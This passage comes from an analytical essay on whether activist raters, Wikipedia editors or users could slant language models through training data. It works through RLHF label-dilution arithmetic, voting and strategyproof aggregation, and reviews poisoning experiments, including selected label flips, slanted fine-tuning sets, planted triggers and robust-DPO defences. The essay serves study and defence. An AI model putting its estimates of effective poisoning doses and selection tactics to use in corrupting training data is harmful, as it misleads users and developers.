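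Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped the largest models. They assume that one document's influence falls in proportion to the amount of training text. They then multiply that influence by the extra weight given to Wikipedia and by the number of times a model sees it, and take both to be three. By their figures, moving from a small model trained on one trillion tokens to one trained on 15 trillion dilutes the effect by a factor of $15/(3 \times 3) \approx 1.7$. Their final estimate is a factor of two to five.

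This looks far too optimistic. In the second test, the activists' edits made up half of the documents used for the additional training, but they are a tiny share of a large model's pretraining data. If the 118 sections averaged 300 tokens, they would total about 35,000 tokens. Even counted nine times over, they would make up about one part in 50 million of a 15-trillion-token dataset. The comparison between one and 15 trillion tokens leaves out this much larger drop in the edits' share.

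The researchers also argue that news stories and campaigners' reports reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. But a model would be trained on that material whether or not anyone had edited Wikipedia. The more widely the facts appear elsewhere, the less difference the edits are likely to make. The study is good evidence that a small model can pick up topic-specific patterns from about a hundred pages when those pages make up much of its additional training, but it is poor evidence about any current chatbot.

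### Spoiling data on the web

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that aims to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them false, misleading or corrupted material. The article treats the movement as both a protest and a security concern, and warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

The movement's aim resembles that of a rater who protests against AI by giving wrong labels, and the movement is evidence that some people are willing to corrupt training data on purpose. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are not trying to do this. Their edits are factual and have survived Wikipedia's normal review. A commenter on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study, argues that such edits make articles more balanced by adding missing considerations.

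### Why activists might prefer public text

People who edit public text avoid most of the obstacles that a rater faces. A Wikipedia editor needs no employer, can choose which article to change and can see whether the change survives. The edited article may reach every company that trains on Wikipedia, and it remains available for later models. Volunteers can also recruit openly and share what works. Brazilek and colleagues call Wikipedia "the most accessible lever available" to animal advocates.

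The study compares Wikipedia editing with lobbying, public campaigns and corporate outreach but never discusses rating work, so it doesn't show that activists considered rating and rejected it. It also presents influence on AI as a largely overlooked second effect of editing, so the volunteers may have been writing mainly for human readers. Rating work is also paid, which is an advantage for a campaigner with little money.

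However, outsiders would not see covert rating. The researchers could isolate the group's work because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit. A rater's labels sit in a company's private dataset, and the rater's contract forbids describing them. Even if other activists were quietly working as raters, the visible ones would be those who used public text.

The reply is much stronger for individuals than for organised groups. Workers talk despite their contracts, and after Mercor's representatives deleted complaints from its official Reddit forum, workers used two unofficial ones. A campaign would also have to find volunteers, explain the plan and keep former members quiet. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of revealing the plan in a given year, a group of 50 would have about a 64% chance of exposure that year, compared with 2% for a rater working alone.

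## How far one rater's labels are diluted

An activist rater who works alone is hard to expose, but their labels are mixed with everyone else's in training. How much their labels count can be calculated with the standard mathematics of RLHF, and depends mainly on how evenly honest raters divide on a question and what fraction of its labels the activist supplies.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

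$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B.$$

The log-odds of preferring A therefore equal the difference in reward. If raters choose A 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the difference is about 0.85. If they split evenly, the difference is zero. OpenAI used this relationship to train InstructGPT's reward model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and developers still use it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight reward models with the Bradley–Terry objective alone (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). DPO applies the same formula directly to the main model.

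Suppose honest raters choose A with probability $p$, and an activist who supplies a share $s$ of the labels always picks B. The recorded rate for A is then

$$q = (1-s)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.70$ and $s = 0.001$, or one label in a thousand, the rate falls from 0.70 to 0.6993 and the log-odds fall by about 0.003. To reverse the majority, the activist has to push $q$ below one half, which requires

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

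| Honest support for A | Recorded rate when $s$ = 0.1% | Fall in log-odds when $s$ = 0.1% | Share needed to reverse the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5195 | 0.002 | 3.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.5994 | 0.002 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0.6993 | 0.003 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.8991 | 0.010 | 44% |

The log-odds fall further on one-sided questions, because a few dissenting labels change the ratio more where dissent is rare. But close questions are much easier to reverse. An activist would need 29% of the labels to reverse the majority at $p = 0.70$ and only 3.8% at $p = 0.52$.

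Reversal matters because of how training uses the scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to earn high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the best model under this trade-off, then

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

(This omits a term that OpenAI sometimes added to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining.) If $\beta = 0.1$, for example, training at $p = 0.70$ multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. The activist's one label in a thousand reduces this to about 4,600, a change no user would notice. At $p = 0.52$ with the same $\beta$, the multiplier is only 2.2, and an activist with 5% of the labels would reduce it to 0.79, so training would favour B. Real training only approximates this optimum, and experiments are needed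 to establish how much a model's answers change.

### How many comparisons are close

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, each rater would pick the majority answer with probability $p \approx 0.84$, and an activist would need about 40% of the labels to reverse a majority. But raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 55%. An activist could then sway that 55% with a much smaller share of the labels. The average agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases.

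*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives more direct evidence from MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters labelled each of 10,000 pairs of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference. MultiPref covers general requests. The figure for political requests is probably higher, since people who agree on the facts about immigration can still disagree about which answer is more helpful.

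Chance can also reverse a close majority, so the result is unreliable even when every rater is honest. If 500 honest raters each label one comparison of the same kind and $p = 0.52$, B comes out ahead about 17% of the time. If an activist supplies 20 of the 500 labels, this rises to about 50%.

### Share of a topic

The share in these formulas is the activist's share of the labels on the question concerned. Imagine a project in which 1,000 raters each supply 100 labels, and 500 of the 100,000 labels concern immigration. An activist supplies 0.1% of all the labels. If the company assigns tasks at random, the activist will label half an immigration comparison on average, too few to change the result. If they manage to label 20, their topic share is 4%, enough to reverse a 52–48 split. If all 100 of their labels concern immigration, their topic share is 20%, and they could reverse the result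 on any question where honest support for A was below 62.5%.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for this focus on topic share. It proves that when RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, the resulting model affects people's welfare just as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks one of that question's labelers at random, in proportion to how many labels each supplied, and gives the answer that person would choose. An activist with 4% of the labels on a question would decide 4% of the draws, regardless of how many labels were collected on unrelated topics such as cookery.

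The proof requires training questions to have the same mix as the questions users later ask, and each person's preferences to be a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, such as its length or tone. Features can connect topics. If a reward model learns from immigration labels that raters dislike hedging, it may apply this to abortion as well, and honest labels on abortion will also correct a slant introduced through immigration labels. The pool of labels that dilutes one rater's is therefore somewhat wider than one topic, though usually much narrower than the whole dataset.

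Random assignment would stop most activists from concentrating their labels on chosen topics, but raters sometimes have some choice over what they label. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. An activist could have used that instruction to skip comparisons about computer code and keep those about immigration, though doing so would have somewhat reduced their pay or hurt their reputation.

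### What majority voting changes

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes plurality or majority voting as a standard way to combine several people's labels for the same pair, sometimes with more weight for raters who have proved reliable. If three honest raters each independently choose A with probability $p$, A wins the majority vote with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. If one of the three is instead an activist who always picks B, A wins only when both of the others choose it, so the probability falls to $p^2$.

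At $p = 0.70$, one activist cuts A's chance of winning from 0.784 to 0.49. At $p = 0.90$, the chance falls only from 0.972 to 0.81. Voting therefore seems to protect settled questions well and contested ones poorly. It also means that the same budget covers fewer pairs, which these figures don't take into account.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes the trade-off by comparing 12,000 examples labelled once each with 4,000 labelled three times each. Suppose an activist supplies 12 of the 12,000 labels and $p = 0.70$. With single labels, A loses an expected 8.4 of the 12,000 examples, or 0.070%. With voting, the activist labels 12 of only 4,000 examples and A loses an expected 3.5 of the 4,000, or 0.088%, so the activist has slightly more influence than with single labels.

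| Honest support for A | A's chance with three honest raters | A's chance with one activist | Activist's effect compared with single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.530 | 0.270 | 1.50 times as large |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 1.26 times as large |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.54 times as large |

The ratio in the last column is $6p(1-p)$, which falls below one when honest support exceeds about 79%. Voting therefore protects settled questions but makes contested ones somewhat more vulnerable. It hardly changes the share of labels an activist needs to reverse a majority, which stays at 3.8% at $p = 0.52$ and rises from 29% to about 32% at $p = 0.70$.

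Voting also hides how divided raters were on close questions. *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models treat contested pairs much as they treat settled ones, so a model can learn a two-to-one decision as firmly as a unanimous one. An alternative is to train on the proportion of votes, recording two out of three as 0.67. The activist then has the same influence as with single labels, and the model can still learn that raters were divided.

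Real schemes can be stricter than a simple majority. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five raters score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise average them. They round the average to a whole number and don't train the reward model on pairs that round to zero.

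If only three people rated a pair, these rules give each of them a veto. Two honest raters might each score A slightly better, while the activist scores B slightly better. The average then rounds to zero, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair. If the honest raters felt more strongly, the scores would differ by too much and the researchers would discard the pair. The activist could also mark both answers as invalid, which is enough to remove the pair. With five raters, the three who agree most may not include the activist, but the activist's invalid mark would still remove the pair.

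A veto has less effect than a false label. At $p = 0.70$, deleting a label for A changes the recorded rate about a third as much as replacing it with a label for B. But this kind of filter doesn't reliably restore the honest result. It removes many of the close comparisons, where an activist has the most influence, and makes the dataset look more consistent than its raters were. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, excluded about half of the annotations collected.

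### How many raters there are

OpenAI's early projects had few raters, and some did much more work than others. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answered questions by searching the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data, with the top five supplying about half. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. To save money, it collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same question, which produced 6 to 36 pairs, but training gave each ranking the same total weight regardless of its number of pairs.

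Anthropic's early data was similarly concentrated. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of it, or 4% each on average. That would be about 6,500 each of the roughly 162,000 comparisons the company collected. Those workers also chose what to discuss with the model.

Suppose one of these workers had devoted a tenth of their comparisons to immigration, and everyone else had devoted a hundredth. That worker would have supplied about 650 of the 2,200 immigration comparisons, or 29%, which is enough to reverse a majority even at $p = 0.70$. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, and Anthropic discouraged repetition and checked its most prolific workers for variety. But it didn't filter workers by how much their choices agreed with other people's, so a worker who raised the subject in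 varied ways might well have passed these checks.

| Project | Raters | Average share of one rater | Honest support below which that share reverses a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Top 5 of 56 | 10% | 55.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | 2.5% | 51.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Most prolific 20 or so | 4% | 52.1% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | More than 6,400 | Under 0.02% | 50.01% |
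| Large OpenAI project, 2026 | More than 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 50.005% |

The last row draws on *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which cites an internal document. At that size, an average rater has practically no influence over the whole dataset. Reversing a 52–48 split on every topic would take about 385 activists among 10,000 equally active raters. One contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answers, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

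However, a project's headcount doesn't show topic shares, or whether a few people still do most of the work.

AI labels dilute an activist's labels only if the two are independent, and in some systems they aren't. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained annotators for a project that produced 26 million usable pairs. To label a new pair, their system found similar pairs that people had already labelled, showed those to several language models as examples, and combined the models' answers.

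A slanted label on immigration could therefore serve as an example for many AI labels on immigration, so counting it as one label among 26 million would greatly understate its influence. The AI judges might disregard an example that conflicted with their own assessment, so their labels might not fully reproduce the slant. But a small group of people whose labels guide an AI judge has more influence than it would in an ordinary pool of 26 million labels.

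### How one labeler could ruin the result

A proposition in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler among any number of honest ones can deprive the group of almost all the benefit the model could have given them. This result seems to contradict the arithmetic of dilution.

In a simplified version of the proof, a hundred honest labelers each prefer answer A to answer B by one unit of reward, and one more labeler gets a tiny benefit from B. The training method estimates a separate reward function for each labeler, adds the functions together and chooses the answer with the highest total. If everybody labels honestly, A wins by almost 100 units.

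But B also has a feature that nobody cares about, perhaps an unusual layout. The strategic rater labels as though this feature were worth slightly more than 100 units. B now has the higher total, so the model gives B, which is worth nothing to the other hundred people.

A labeler who can only choose between two answers can still convey a preference of 100 units by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by one unit picks it about 73% of the time, while someone who prefers it by 100 units picks it practically every time. Given enough comparisons, fitting the model to perfectly consistent choices therefore produces a very large estimate of preference strength.

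The result depends on several assumptions:

- The method knows who supplied each label and fits a reward function to each person.
- Everyone supplies unlimited labels that cover the full range of possible answers.
- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features that the method already knows.
- The method adds up the strengths of people's preferences, so one person's large number can outweigh many small ones.
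- The honest labelers each have weak preferences. In the proof, each one's strength is the maximum a person can report divided by the number of honest labelers.

Ordinary pooled training instead fits one reward model to everyone's labels and gives each comparison equal weight. In the same example, the hundred honest labelers choose A 73% of the time. If the strategic labeler always chooses B, the recorded rate falls to 72% and A's lead in reward falls from 1.00 to 0.96, so A's reward is still well above B's. The proposition is also correct, but it applies to a different training method.

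The last assumption also limits the harm. In the proof, each honest labeler cares less about the outcome as the number of honest labelers grows, and their combined loss never exceeds what one person with the strongest permitted preference could lose. The model can be almost worthless compared with the best available one because the best one was worth little to each person. Pooled labels are also easy to reverse when honest preferences are weak, so questions with weak honest preferences are vulnerable in both calculations.

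Wojtowicz and colleagues find, more reassuringly, that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. A labeler then controls only the direction of each choice and cannot exaggerate the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early practice of weighting every comparison equally had roughly this effect, though Anthropic included a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference.

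Strategyproofness is little reassurance to a company worried about activists, because it doesn't require raters to follow the company's instructions. An activist who chooses B every time, even when the instructions favour A, keeps their ordinary share of the vote.

Pooled training may also leave some room for tactical lying when a question has more than two possible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that pooling can amount to a Borda count, a voting system in which an answer earns a point for every rival it beats in each voter's ranking. Voters can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite answer last.

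Suppose nine raters rank four answers, with three points for first place, two for second and none for last. Five raters put A first and B second, four put B first and A second, and everybody puts C and D below them. A beats B by 23 points to 22. If one of B's supporters dishonestly moves A to last place, A drops to 21 and B wins. An activist might therefore mislabel comparisons between A and C as well as between A and B. In a large pool, the same tactic would change the winner only in very close contests.

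### What the remedy costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a fully strategyproof method, one that gives no labeler any incentive to misreport, can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best attainable total reward, where $k$ is the number of labelers. The argument adapts a classic theorem that, with three or more options, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must essentially either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If 40 labelers each have a different favourite but all share a second choice they like almost as much, following one of them satisfies one person, when the shared choice would have nearly satisfied all 40.

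This is also a worst case. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a strategyproof method on four sets of real human choices, including 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot answers, it lost only a limited part of the best attainable welfare. Their theory allows far greater losses when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, but the data did not have this pattern.

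*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method that leaves labelers a small incentive to misreport in exchange for better results. The method estimates each labeler's reward function, allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, and takes the median weight that labelers place on each feature. It then chooses the model that performs best under the most pessimistic median consistent with the data. Making an outlier more extreme does not change the median. If four labelers give a feature weights of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, and a fifth reports −100, the average is −19.2 but the median is still 1.

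The method falls short of the best attainable model by an amount that is, at most, roughly

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + C_2\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of labels each supplies, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ reflect constants, logarithmic factors and how well the labels cover the possible answers. More labelers bring the median closer to the average, which shrinks the $C_1$ term, but they also increase the $C_2$ term. To stop that term growing when the number of labelers doubles, each person has to supply four times as many labels, or eight times as many in total.

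The guarantee also holds only if the company records who supplied each label and a model can change each feature of its answers independently of the others. Because a median ignores how strongly raters feel, the method can overrule a minority that honestly cares a great deal about something.

The remedy needs many labels from each rater, so it is poorly suited to the large pools that best dilute a lone activist's labels. Wang and colleagues kept three annotations for each of about 40,000 pairs, from more than 6,400 raters. That is roughly 19 annotations per rater, far too few to estimate a detailed reward function for each one.

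## Experiments with small amounts of slanted training data

Calculating how much the rest of the data dilutes a few slanted labels predicts how far those labels move a reward score, but not how the trained model will answer users. To find out, researchers have deliberately added slanted or reversed data to training and measured how the model changed. Most used models far smaller than today's chatbots, and all had more control over the data than a rater has.

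### Slanted written answers

The best-known experiment dates from 2024. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six American political topics and answer each one twice, once from the left and once from the right. They then trained two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on about 1,000 answers at a time, all on one topic and leaning the same way. Afterwards GPT-4 classified each model's own answers as left, right or neutral, which gave a score for every topic:

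$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{left}}$ are the shares of answers that leaned each way, so the score runs from −1 to 1.

Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics they hadn't been trained on. Training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science. Some rightward shifts came close to 2, the largest possible.

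The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B on smaller sets of slanted answers about gender and sexuality, then measured the effect on race, the economy and immigration. A hundred left-leaning answers moved the scores for race and the economy close to −1, and moved immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved race and the economy well to the right but barely moved immigration. A hundred examples can therefore be enough to shift other topics, but not every topic in both directions. Those hundred answers were the entire additional training set, so no honest data diluted them.

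In a separate test, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers with Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 general-purpose examples. The slanted answers shifted the model substantially, although they made up only about 2% of the total. But few of Alpaca's examples are likely to take a position on gender, so the slanted answers probably supplied most of the data on that subject. The test is therefore probably less like an activist's situation than the 2% share makes it sound.

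The scores may also exaggerate what users would notice. Chen and colleagues' prompt for eliciting answers asks the model for a distinct political position, although it allows a neutral one. Users normally give no such instruction when they ask a chatbot about immigration. The evidence for the shifts does not depend entirely on GPT-4's classifications, though, because the trained models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz with its own scoring.

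Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to resemble real annotation. To match the experiment, an activist rater would need a job writing answers, all of them about the subject of their activism. Katya's writing tasks took hours each. At three hours per answer, 100 answers would take about two months of full-time work, and 1,000 would take well over a year.

Later, in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 to represent five positions in American politics rather than just left and right. For instance, one position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, and the next is to move to renewable energy over a decade. Training separated the positions much better than a prompt telling the model which one to adopt. This is good evidence that small models can learn subtle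 political differences. But the researchers drew on 250,760 statements by 447 politicians, as well as party manifestos and bills before Congress, so the study doesn't show that a few examples are enough to teach these differences.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used much smaller amounts of slanted data. Their slanted examples paired prompts in African American English with toxic, stereotyped answers, and made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. At 1%, or about 40 examples in 4,000, a small Llama model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. Here too, the ordinary data probably contained few decent answers to prompts in the dialect, so there was little to counteract the slanted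 examples.

### Reversed preference labels

Many raters only vote on answers, so experiments with reversed labels come closer to their job. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, assume that the attacker is an annotator who can change a label but not the question or the answers. They reversed 5% of the labels in two public datasets to make models write longer answers, a goal that is not political but is easy to measure. They used DPO to train Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Answers became 25% to 44% longer with the smaller dataset and 55% to 163% longer with the larger one.

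The larger dataset is the public version of Anthropic's early comparisons, so it can be used to check whether one of Anthropic's busiest raters could have done the same. Five per cent of its 160,800 labels is 8,040, more than the average of about 6,500 that such a rater supplied. By calculating which labels to reverse, Kusaka and colleagues needed to reverse 20% to 30% fewer on this dataset, although the answers then became only 27% to 127% longer.

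The largest reduction leaves about 5,600 labels, which is no more than a busy rater submits in total. But the calculation picks those labels from the whole dataset, so a rater who handled 4% of the comparisons would on average have seen only about 225 of them. The calculation also requires access to everyone else's labels.

Which labels are reversed can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. They reversed some labels at random and chose others to reverse using the internal workings of a reward model trained on the original data. The scores below come from a standard test of whether a reward model ranks safe answers above unsafe ones.

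| Reward model | No labels reversed | 0.5% selected | 0.5% random | 5% selected | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92.3 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 71.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.9 | 86.9 | 94.7 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

Reversing the selected 0.5% of labels, about 510, lowered safety scores by eight or nine points. Reversing ten times as many at random had almost no effect on safety, although it lowered scores for ordinary chat by about five points. Someone protesting against AI by clicking wrong answers at random might therefore do some general damage, but would have to supply 5% of the labels.

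The random result roughly matches the dilution formula. The selected labels probably had a larger effect because they were concentrated on the patterns from which the reward model learned to score safety, so they made up much more than 0.5% of the evidence for those patterns.

An activist's choices would fall between these extremes, since activists can read the answers but can't see inside the model. Shi and colleagues also tried a cruder method that selected labels using only the reward model's scores. When they reversed 0.5% of the labels this way, the smaller model lost 2.4 points and the larger one lost 1.6. Raters don't normally see those scores either, and they can't choose freely from 102,000 comparisons. The experiment stopped at the reward model, so it is unknown how a chatbot trained with it would behave.

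Many other reports of large effects from very small amounts of training data involve planted triggers. Abbas and colleagues describe earlier work in which about 100 written examples made a model fail whenever a prompt contained the words "Joe Biden". These examples created a backdoor like the one Casper and colleagues warned about, rather than a political slant.

### How many labels it takes to control a model

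Theoretical estimates are much larger when the attacker wants to control a model's overall behaviour. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how many preference samples an attacker needs to impose a chosen pattern of behaviour, for both RLHF and DPO. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports that, under this analysis, the number of samples an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If 500 pairs were enough against a dataset of 10,000, an attacker would need about 50,000 against a dataset of a million.

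Yang and colleagues derive a related limit for reversed labels. They use a simplified model trained with DPO, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Every label pushes the model in some direction, and training settles where the pushes balance. Let $g$ be the total push that the honest data would exert on a model already at the attacker's target, and $\beta$, as before, the weight on the drift penalty. Reversing one label changes the total push by at most $2\beta$, so the number of reversed labels $K$ must satisfy

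$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

Doubling the amount of honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum number of reversed labels, because the honest data has about twice the opposing effect. This agrees with the dilution formula, which depends on the activist's share rather than the raw count.

The experiments in the same paper are tiny, with 7 of 50 labels reversed in one and 10 of 401 in another. The researchers chose which labels to reverse and then defined the target as the model those reversals would produce. The numbers therefore don't show how few reversed labels it would take to reach a target chosen in advance.

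These results are compatible with Shi and colleagues' 0.5% figure, because damaging one ability is a much smaller task than controlling everything a model does. Slanting a model's answers on immigration is also a narrow goal, but it requires a consistent change in one direction, and honest labels on immigration would work against that change.

### Learning the pairs without adopting the stance

An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to an activist's aim, because it tried to give a model an opinion through preference training. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues used DPO to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the research model Pythia-2.8B, on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured a negative stance towards AI. In those pairs, the chosen answer expressed the stance and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

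| Model | Slanted pairs ranked as intended, before and after | New answers showing the stance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5%, then 98.7% | 1%, then 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3%, then 99.6% | 1%, then 7% |

Both models learned to rank nearly all the slanted pairs as intended, but most of their new answers about AI did not show the stance. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between 30% and 7%, but it is unlikely to explain why both models learned to rank the pairs so much better than they learned to express the stance in new answers.

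One person would rarely supply 10% of a large dataset. The researchers also wrote or chose the text of both answers, whereas a rater who only votes can reward a slanted answer only if the model produces one. Before this training, about 1% of the models' answers on AI showed the negative stance. At that rate, about one comparison in 50 would include such an answer, so a rater who labelled 100 comparisons on AI would have about two chances to reward it.

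### Why writing gives more influence than voting

Wu and colleagues suggest that the weak result may come from the way DPO works. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in a pair,

$$m = \ln p(\text{chosen}) - \ln p(\text{rejected}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model would write each answer. Training can increase $m$ by making the chosen answer more likely, but also by making the rejected one less likely. Suppose the two log-probabilities start at −100 and −98, so that $m = -2$. If training moves them to −102 and −110, then $m = 8$. The model now clearly ranks the chosen answer higher, but it has become less likely to write it. Some of the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not show the stance at all.

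Training on a written answer minimises $-\ln p(\text{answer})$, which falls only if that answer becomes more likely. The training signal also applies to every token, so the model learns the writer's facts, emphasis and phrasing along with the conclusion.

A written answer can convey much more information than a vote, as a rough calculation shows. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit. If a model's perplexity on a text is 8, each token carries three bits on average, so an answer of 130 tokens, or about 100 words, carries about 390 bits. Most of those bits have nothing to do with politics, but the writer controls the content, while a voter can only choose between existing answers. If both answers are balanced, voting for either does little to advance a cause.

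Wu and colleagues' tests with written answers produced much stronger effects. In one test, 266 training examples (2% of the total) contained refusals of harmless requests on two sensitive subjects. After training, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92% of new requests of this kind, and Google's Gemma 3 4B refused 99.7%. In another test, 100 training examples (1% of the total) labelled texts about AI as negative regardless of their content. A small Qwen model then labelled at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative, though none were.

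This isn't a controlled comparison of writing and voting, because refusing a request or choosing the label "negative" is simpler than working an opinion into an essay. The dose also doesn't determine the effect. In other versions of the labelling test, 200 examples produced the intended label less than 8% of the time. Still, written answers had a far more reliable effect at a fifth or a tenth of the dose, which fits the mathematics.

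Kusaka and colleagues similarly say that voting limits an attacker more. An activist would therefore do better in a job like Katya's than in one that only involves comparisons.

### One user's votes

Some companies also train models on ordinary users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single user who controlled only their own prompts and votes could change what a model told everyone. In experiments mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, hundreds of interactions could be enough. The resulting model repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code.

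In a different test, the researchers inserted false text directly, as 200 of 2,000 training examples. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions, while its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. These are the study's most dramatic figures, but they don't measure what votes alone can do.

A paid rater usually has less freedom than this user, who decided what to ask, although the early Anthropic raters who chose their own subjects had similar freedom. Political slant is also harder to train into a model than an invented fact, because other people's feedback is unlikely to contradict an invented fact.

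Hillel and colleagues argue that a larger dataset may not protect a company, because Souly and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. If that were true of political slant, the dilution formula would greatly understate the risk. But Souly and colleagues studied planted triggers, whereas the reversed labels in Kusaka and colleagues' experiment had to compete with honest ones, and it took thousands of reversed labels to change the length of answers.

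### Training that resists reversed labels

Companies can also try to make training less sensitive to false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that calculates in advance how much each comparison would affect a simplified model if someone had reversed its label. The method then discards the $K$ comparisons with the largest potential effect, where $K$ is the most false labels the company expects. It does not try to identify which labels are false. A gentler version gives the $K$ comparisons less weight instead of discarding them.

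The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 labels, which they call "a severe stress test". They measured how far the trained model's preferences among answers drifted from those of a model trained on the original labels. When they reversed the labels with the largest potential effect, drift was 0.155 under ordinary training, 0.064 when the comparisons were given less weight and 0.018 when they were discarded. This test strongly favours the defence, because the defence discards the same comparisons that the attacker altered.

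Discarding comparisons helped much less when the researchers reversed labels to push the model towards a particular target. Drift fell from 0.130 to 0.118, and both figures include the benefit of an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The defence has a cost because it also removes honest labels, and often informative ones. If $N$ is the number of comparisons and $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are their potential effects in descending order, $K$ reversed labels can change the average push in ordinary training by at most

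$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j.$$

Yang and colleagues' explicit guarantee for the version that discards comparisons is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j + K s_{K+1}\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N-K}\right).$$

The defence's guarantee is looser than the limit for ordinary training because it allows for the loss of honest labels, so the case for the defence depends on experiments. In tests on three datasets, versions with the extra penalty reduced drift when attackers had reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer reversed labels, the defence could distort the model more than the attack did. A company worried about 20 false labels among 100,000 would probably do better to keep its current training method.

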